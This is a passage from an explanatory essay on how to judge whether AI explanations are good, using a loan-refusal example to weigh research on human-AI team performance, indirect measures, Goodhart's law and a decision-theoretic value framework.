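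The doctors were harder to sway. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. This could be valuable in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test, but diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure it.

Total accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people evaluated ideas with recommendations from an AI. Written explanations made them especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, so they rejected more ideas that an expert panel thought should have advanced. If loan officers reacted the same way, the bank would refuse more people who would have repaid.

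### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that the results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

In Fok and Weld's best case, an AI predicts whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a line drawn along the route. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld cite an experiment of this kind by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations did lead to complementary performance. The check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because there may be another route even if the line crosses a wall.

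If people could perfectly verify every answer, they would accept all the right ones and solve the remaining cases themselves:

team accuracy = q + (1 − q) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time, helping someone who is right 80% of the time. The team would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even a very poor AI would help a little. For the person and the AI that are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives 84%. The team with the empty sentence and the more accurate AI also scored 84%, so that score could come from an ideal explanation or a worthless one.

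Highlights in a review don't let a reader check whether the AI has judged it correctly. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, as she would have without the AI. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results. Highlights can work for a different kind of question. If the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader only has to read that sentence to check the answer.

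Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation.

This support is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public. One of the five successes, the quiz experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had listed it as a case without complementary performance because the AI was better than top players.

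In a fairer test, researchers would decide in advance which explanations ought to help. Fok and Weld suggest one in which participants see a maze with three exits and have to say which is closest to the entrance. Showing a line to the AI's chosen exit shouldn't help much, because the other two might be closer. Showing the shortest routes to all three exits should help, because people can compare them.

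Fok and Weld's account fits less well when people learn something from explanations that they can use later. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) gave experts a series of prediction tasks and let them hand over any task to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they handed over tasks more often and more effectively. The explanation came before the tasks, so it couldn't have helped them verify any particular answer. Fok and Weld limit their claim to advice on individual cases, so this isn't strictly a counterexample, but it does show that explanations can improve the joint work of people and AI in ways other than verification.

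A loan officer can check the entries on Ruth's record but can't verify from any explanation that Ruth would default, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

### When explanations make no difference

If an experiment finds that explanations don't improve team performance, the benefit may be too small for it to detect. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, and their averages for beer reviews suggest that explanations improved performance by at most about one percentage point over showing only the AI's confidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment had only three fraud analysts, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

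Even a precise null result doesn't show why an explanation failed to improve the team's performance. The explanation may have been unfaithful or uninformative. Bansal and colleagues partly tested this possibility by replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. But the researcher chose phrases that were convincing, which wouldn't necessarily expose the AI's mistakes.

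The task may also leave little room for explanations to improve the team's performance. On book reviews, there were few cases that the AI got right and people found hard, so even an excellent explanation could have added little. People may also be able to judge when to doubt the AI mostly from its confidence, in which case even an informative explanation might not improve on showing the confidence alone.

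People may also not pay attention to the explanations. Fok and Weld mention this as an alternative to their own account, since someone who doesn't think about an explanation can't benefit from its quality. How the AI's answer is displayed matters too. Workers saw the AI's answer and highlights before judging the review themselves, which may have anchored them to its view. For the law-school questions, the researchers put the AI's answer in a separate panel, and more people used it to check an answer they had already reached.

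Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving another group an explanation that plainly settles the answer, like the line through the maze. If that group doesn't improve either, the cause is probably attention or the display. If it does improve, people were able and willing to use an explanation, and the one under test either contained too little or didn't suit the task. An individual success, such as the one *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports, needs a similar check, with a group that gets an empty explanation instead.

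## Whether indirect measures can show that an explanation is good

The bank could report how well strangers predict its model's output from Ruth's letter, how satisfied applicants are, how often officers accept the output and how many of the officers' decisions are right. These measures are indirect because they record the letter's effects on people. A sceptic can object that none of them assesses the explanation itself.

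### The objection step by step

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An effect on people is evidence that an explanation is good only if good explanations produce that effect.
2. Each effect that researchers measure can occur without a good explanation and fail to occur despite one.
3. So none of these effects assesses goodness directly.

Premise 1 is too strict. Suppose that careful banks check the reasons they give applicants and also write politely, and that applicants like polite letters. Satisfaction would then be a sign that the reasons are true, even though the politeness caused it. An effect only has to be more common with good explanations than with bad ones to count as evidence.

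Suppose half of the bank's letters are good, and 80% of the good letters but only 40% of the bad ones improve strangers' predictions. Out of 100 letters, 40 good ones and 20 bad ones would improve predictions, so a letter that improves them has a 67% chance of being good, up from 50%. If good and bad letters improved predictions equally often, the chance would stay at 50%.

To find the 80% and the 40%, someone has to sort the letters into good and bad by other means. Some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes, but doctors can still use fever as a sign of infection because laboratories can detect many infections independently. Explainable AI has a similar independent check for faithfulness in a few artificial tasks. When Baer and colleagues made their highlighting less correct, people's predictions got worse on average. This supports using prediction as a sign of correctness,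 at least for highlighted graphs, but nobody has an equivalent test for goodness as a whole.

Premise 2 is easier to defend.

| Effect | How it can occur without a good explanation | How it can be absent despite a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions of the AI | The letter gives away the decision | The reader could already predict it |
| Satisfaction | The reader likes an invented reason | The true reason is unwelcome |
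| Acceptance of the output | The letter argues fluently for a wrong output | The letter reveals that the output is wrong |
| Better team decisions | The reader defers more to a more accurate AI | The AI's confidence already tells the reader enough |

The measures are still useful despite these possibilities, and researchers can rule some of the possibilities out. They can test people on cases that the explanation doesn't cover, compare the explanation with an empty one, or count right and wrong outputs separately. If the effect remains, it is stronger evidence. The last column matters most when an explanation has no effect, because the researcher may then wrongly conclude that the explanation is bad.

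The conclusion therefore holds only because it includes the word "directly". The sceptic has shown that the measures are fallible and that researchers have rarely checked them against an independent standard. To prove the measures worthless, the sceptic would have to show that the effects are no more common with good explanations than with bad ones. Baer and colleagues' results are evidence that they are more common with good ones.

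Premise 2 also assumes that an explanation can help people and still be bad. Someone who defines a good explanation as one that helps people will reject the table's last row, because by that definition a letter that improves decisions is good.

### When researchers aim at the score

Even a measure that tracks goodness may stop doing so once people try to score well on it, an idea known as Goodhart's law. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to explanations.

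Suppose all of the bank's letters have the same dry tone. Applicants then give higher ratings mainly to letters with clear, true reasons, so the ratings are a useful measure of the reasons. The bank then starts to reward its writers for high ratings. The writers find that a warm opening raises a rating more easily than a better reason does, and soon the letters differ mostly in warmth. Ratings stay high, but they are now a poor measure of the reasons.

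Schuff and colleagues looked for such a decline in HotpotQA, a public competition for question-answering systems. Each system receives a question and passages from ten Wikipedia articles, then gives an answer and selects the sentences that support it, which serve as the explanation. The organisers rank systems by joint-F1, a score that compares both the answer and the sentences with those that human annotators chose. No user takes part, so joint-F1 isn't an indirect measure, but researchers often assume that a higher score means more benefit to users.

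The researchers took ten systems from the competition and added five artificial ones. Each of 75 online workers rated one system's answers and explanations for 25 questions, so every system had five raters. The researchers calculated how well joint-F1 agreed with these ratings, comparing only systems submitted within the same 12 months. The agreement fell from moderate to weak over about three years and became negative for some ratings.

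This fits Goodhart's law, but the ten systems were spread over three years, so each period had only a few, and chance can easily change the ranking of so few. The later systems may also have been more alike, which would make their ranking less stable.

One of the artificial systems gives clearer evidence that the score and the ratings differ. It returned exactly the answers and sentences that the annotators had chosen, so its joint-F1 was perfect. Yet participants rated at least seven of the ten real systems as more usable. Apparently the annotators had not chosen what these participants wanted.

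The same could happen with measures taken from people. If the bank kept rewriting its letters to help strangers predict its decisions, it might end up stating the decision in the letter because that is easiest, which is the problem of leakage. Schuff and colleagues recommend regularly checking automatic scores against people's ratings or behaviour, and reporting several scores without averaging them, since a trick that raises one score will often lower another.

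To avoid an arbitrary average, Schuff and colleagues rank systems in groups. They put a system in the top group if no other system beats it on one score while at least matching it on the rest. They then remove that group and repeat the process with the remaining systems. When they did this with human ratings, 8 of the 15 systems shared first place, including an artificial system that paired the correct sentences with random answers. They acknowledge that too many systems can end up in the top group when there are many scores and few systems. The bank may therefore still have nearly as many candidates as it started with.

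### One set of meals, two tasks

If goodness were a single quality that every indirect measure tracked, the measures should usually favour the same explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these measures agree in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

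Participants saw one kind of explanation for half of the photographs and another kind for the rest. An example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar. A rule-based explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised as the main nutrients. Both could expose a mistake. For example, one list included avocado and bacon although the plate held apples and beets.

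In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers told them the true fat content, so they didn't need to know about nutrition. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 had only the recommendation and 18 had no help.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
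| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI** | | |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher's choice between examples and rules would have depended on the measure. People predicted about equally well with either. They preferred examples after the prediction task, but after the decision task most preferred and trusted the rules, even though examples helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes.

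Even team performance can lead to different conclusions, depending on whether it is measured on all the AI's recommendations or only the wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because most of the recommendations were right and people did about equally well on those. Weighting the figures in the table by how often the AI was right gives about 74% for examples and 73% for rules, but the difference was 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

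Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference between the tasks. People who have to predict an AI's decisions must study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can skip them. In the prediction task, participants found the rules more mentally demanding. In the decision task, people may have accepted the AI's recommendation to avoid that effort, and perhaps took the more demanding explanations as a sign that the AI was competent.

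The researchers also had 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of the 11 preferred examples, as most people had in the prediction task. That fits the account, but an eight-to-three split could easily be chance.

The researchers recruited separate samples for the two experiments and paid them differently, so some of the reversal in preferences could be due to who took part. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the share who preferred examples fell from 62% to 37%. The result for the AI's mistakes is less certain, because the AI made six mistakes in 24 photographs and each participant saw only about three with each kind of explanation. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report the same main results.

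The simulated AI limits the conclusions more, because no model produced these explanations and so nobody can say which kind was more faithful. The experiments therefore can't show which measure came closest to goodness. They also compared only two kinds of explanation, so they can't show how often the measures would disagree across twenty kinds. But they show that a researcher can't safely use one measure in place of another. Either some of the measures track something other than goodness, or an explanation can be good for one use and worse for another.

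### Goodness as usefulness for a stated decision

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that explanations are valuable only insofar as they lead to better outcomes in a well-defined task. This would answer the sceptic, because better decisions would be what makes an explanation good, not just a sign of some further quality that a measure could miss. The disagreement over the meals would also be less puzzling, because the examples were better for catching mistakes and people's preferences wouldn't matter.

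Buchholz and Harding and colleagues also judged explanations by their purpose, but Hullman and colleagues add a way to calculate how much any explanation could help. The researcher first has to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact on which success depends (the state), a score for each action in each state, and how likely each state is given the available information. Three values then follow:

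theoretic value = R(inputs) − R(nothing)

complementary value = R(people's judgments and inputs) − R(people's judgments)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average score of an ideal reasoner who has the information in brackets, knows all the probabilities, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. B is the average score that real people achieve, so researchers need an experiment to measure it.

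The theoretic value is what someone could gain by using the details of each case perfectly. The complementary value is what those details could add to the judgments people make without the AI. The behavioural value is the difference the explanation actually makes.

Suppose a doctor must decide which patients should have a biopsy, and 40% of patients have the disease. The score takes the same form as the one the researchers use for a biopsy decision in their 2026 revision. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while no biopsy always scores 0.5. The doctor should therefore do a biopsy whenever the patient's risk of disease is above 0.5.

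| What the ideal reasoner knows | Risk of disease | Best choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate | 0.4 for everyone | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| The inputs | 0.7 for half, 0.1 for half | Biopsy for the half at 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Only the explanation | 0.6 for half, 0.2 for half | Biopsy for the half at 0.6 | 0.55 |

With the inputs, the average is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6, so the theoretic value is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The explanation also splits the patients into two halves, but it puts one in six of each half in the wrong group. The risks it shows are therefore closer together, and the best average is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55.

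Suppose that doctors' unaided judgments also sort patients into risks of 0.6 and 0.2, and contain no information beyond what is in the inputs. The complementary value is then 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. If real doctors score 0.51 without the explanation and 0.55 with it, its behavioural value is 0.04. The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. For example, doctors who biopsied everyone would score 0.4, and they would gain 0.2 if the explanation led them to biopsy exactly the right half.

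In an example about house prices, Hullman and colleagues calculated that knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had people's price estimates, the reduction would be only 9 points. People had therefore already used much of the information that an explanation might help them extract.

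These calculations can help researchers find out why an explanation failed to improve decisions. A theoretic value near zero would mean that the task left little room for improvement. Researchers could calculate this value before paying for an experiment.

The result depends heavily on the scores. In the 2025 version of the biopsy example, a needless biopsy loses 100 points, no biopsy loses 10 and a biopsy that finds the disease loses none, so a biopsy is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.9. No patient in the invented case has a risk that high, so the theoretic value is zero, although the patients and the explanation haven't changed. When researchers are unsure about the scores, Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for a range of scoring rules and using the lowest. Here the lowest would be zero, which is cautious but not very informative.

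A bigger limitation is that the formulas for the theoretic and complementary values don't include the explanation, so both values are the same for a careful letter, an invented one and a blank page. Researchers can also calculate what an explanation conveys by itself, as in the last row of the table, but not what doctors gain from it. To measure that gain, they need the behavioural value, which is a measure of team performance. The reply to the sceptic therefore provides a useful standard of comparison, but it relies on the same kind of experiment as before.

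### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Hullman and colleagues also prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the AI's prediction. They assume that the method calculates the explanation from the inputs and the prediction by a fixed rule. Any two patients with the same inputs and prediction then get the same explanation, so seeing it can't separate patients whom the reasoner couldn't already separate:

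p(disease | inputs, prediction, explanation) = p(disease | inputs, prediction)

If the probabilities stay the same, so does the best action. In the biopsy case, the reasoner knows from the inputs that a patient's risk is 0.7. Learning that the explanation puts this patient in the group at 0.6 doesn't change the patient's risk, and the best average score is still 0.6. The proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information by a fixed rule can't make it more useful for any decision.

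Real doctors can still benefit from an explanation because they don't use the inputs perfectly. A doctor may not know how much a faint shadow on an X-ray raises the risk, and an explanation that draws attention to it could improve her estimate. Another doctor may judge the risk correctly but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation may help him decide whether to follow the AI.

Fok and Weld think that an explanation has to let people verify the AI's answer. Hullman and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without doing so if people know enough about the subject to compare the AI's reasons with their own. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can't do this and would need an explanation that contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right.

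But if a good explanation is a useful one, the same explanation gets worse as its readers get better at reasoning. A complete and faithful explanation would be worthless to a perfect reasoner. We could accept this by saying that how good an explanation is always depends on the reader. It is harder to accept that "risk: 70%" might be the best explanation for the doctor. Hullman and colleagues do count a stated probability as a way of explaining a prediction. In a blog post about the work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI. The number might well help the doctor more than a page of reasons, but it doesn't explain why the AI chose it.

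### Random highlights and a hidden model

The 2026 revision applies the framework to data from earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether reviews were genuine or fake. One kind of explanation highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the AI's model, and another highlighted ten words at random. According to Hullman and colleagues, highlighting the words with the most weight raised people's accuracy by 0.10, and highlighting random words raised it by 0.07.

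Random highlights contain no information about the model, but if a good explanation is a useful one, they were still about 70% as good as the real highlights. They may have helped by making people read more closely or defer more to the AI. Someone who equates goodness with usefulness could count only the remaining 0.03 as the value of the explanation's content. That seems sensible, but it means judging the explanation by the cause of the improvement as well as its size.

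The second reanalysis uses the decisions, AI advice and explanations from Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, where explanations hadn't significantly improved accuracy over the AI's confidence alone. A ceiling on performance would be especially useful there, but it is hard to calculate for text because every review is different. An ideal reasoner who learned from such data would see each review once, with its correct answer, and would appear to know every answer.

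Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and treating each group as a single input. They warn that people's scores could then exceed the calculated ceiling unless participants see the same simplified inputs. Participants in the original experiments read whole reviews, so the ceilings for the two reanalyses are best treated as estimates.

The researchers also simulated an audit of a trained model. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor had to decide whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments. The explanation described up to five patterns of activity in the model's network. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into thousands of simpler patterns, found these patterns, and another language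 model put them into words.

A language model, rather than human auditors, made the decisions with and without the explanations, so the result can't establish how much such explanations would help people. But the design raises an important question about the proof, because the unknown fact here is about the model rather than the world.

### When the unknown is the model

Suppose an auditor knows that the bank uses one of two equally likely models. Model A relies on debts and model B on late payments. Both estimate Ruth's risk at 31%. The auditor scores 1 for naming the right model and 0 otherwise.

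With only Ruth's details and the 31%, even an ideal reasoner can only guess whether the bank used A or B, and scores 0.5. A faithful attribution would assign most of the points to debts if the bank used A and to late payments if it used B. The reasoner would then score 1, so the explanation is worth the difference, 0.5.

This is consistent with the proof, whose main assumption fails here. Ruth's details and the 31% no longer determine the explanation, because it also depends on which model produced the estimate. The formula for the theoretic value also fails as a ceiling. It gives zero because Ruth's details alone don't reveal which model the bank uses, yet an explanation can raise the score by 0.5.

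We could restore the result by also giving the ideal reasoner the whole model. The reasoner could then work out the attribution, so seeing it would add nothing. But people usually want an explanation because they don't have the whole model or can't make sense of it. The proof therefore applies to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ill, but not to an auditor or developer who wants to know what a model is doing.

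Faithfulness also matters more to the auditor. An attribution that highlighted debts whichever model the bank used would leave the score at 0.5, as would random highlights. The explanation is useful to the auditor only if it varies with the model, so here usefulness and faithfulness mostly go together.

They still aren't the same. A slip of paper reading "model B" would also score 1, but it would tell the auditor nothing about how B works. She could use it only to answer this question, while the attribution could also help her notice that B gives great weight to a single late payment. A defender of usefulness could reply that the attribution is more useful overall, because the auditor has more than one decision to make. That is fair, but it requires a list of her future decisions, and auditors often ask for explanations because they don't yet know what they will find.

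### People with nothing to decide

Suppose another lender gives Ruth the money. She won't apply to the bank again, her record is correct, and she wouldn't challenge the refusal whatever the letter contained. She still wants to know why the bank turned her down. Her actions don't depend on the answer, so the explanation has no value to her by the decision-based measure.

The legal right to an explanation seems to remain in such a case, even though the European court said that its main purpose was to let people contest decisions. A defender of usefulness could say that the bank should explain every refusal because it doesn't know in advance which applicants have been wronged, and that doing so improves decisions on average. This is a good reason to send the letters, but it makes Ruth's letter valuable only because of what similar letters do for other people.

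Readers of Jessica's blog post raised related objections. One argued that judging people with a system they can't see into disrespects them, and that an explanation might repair some of the harm. This reader imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. Its prediction is based on the department's mistreatment of women. Some students might enrol out of indignation if they learned this. If decisions are scored by the student's later satisfaction, the explanation has made the decision worse, yet it would be wrong to withhold it.

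Another reader pointed out that a radiologist is responsible for her diagnosis. If she can't review an AI's reasoning, she may sensibly refuse to use the AI, however accurate it is. Explanations could then be worth having because they let her answer for her decisions, even if those decisions are slightly less accurate than the AI's.

Jessica agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly, and the 2025 paper ends with a similar concession. In the physics case, for instance, the score left out the student's sense of justice, which researchers could add. But if researchers change the score whenever a plainly good explanation does badly on it, they must already have some idea of what a good explanation is that didn't come from the score, and they are adjusting the score to fit it.

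The best defence may be that the framework allows belief to be treated as a kind of action. For Ruth, the state would be the main reason for the refusal, her action would be to name the reason she believes, and she would score 1 if she was right. If she initially thought her debts and her late payments were equally likely to be the main reason, a clear and faithful letter would raise her expected score from 0.5 to 1. The explanation would be useful even if she had no plans to act on it.

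Empty sentences and random highlights don't raise Ruth's score, and an invented reason lowers it if she believes it. But the score now measures whether she has learned something true about the model, which is close to what people mean when they say a good explanation must be faithful and understood. Hullman and colleagues accept a similar score for a developer who wants to know which concepts a model has learned, though they would find it more convincing if the developer went on to build a better model. Ruth isn't building anything or applying for a loan, so only a score for true belief could apply to her.
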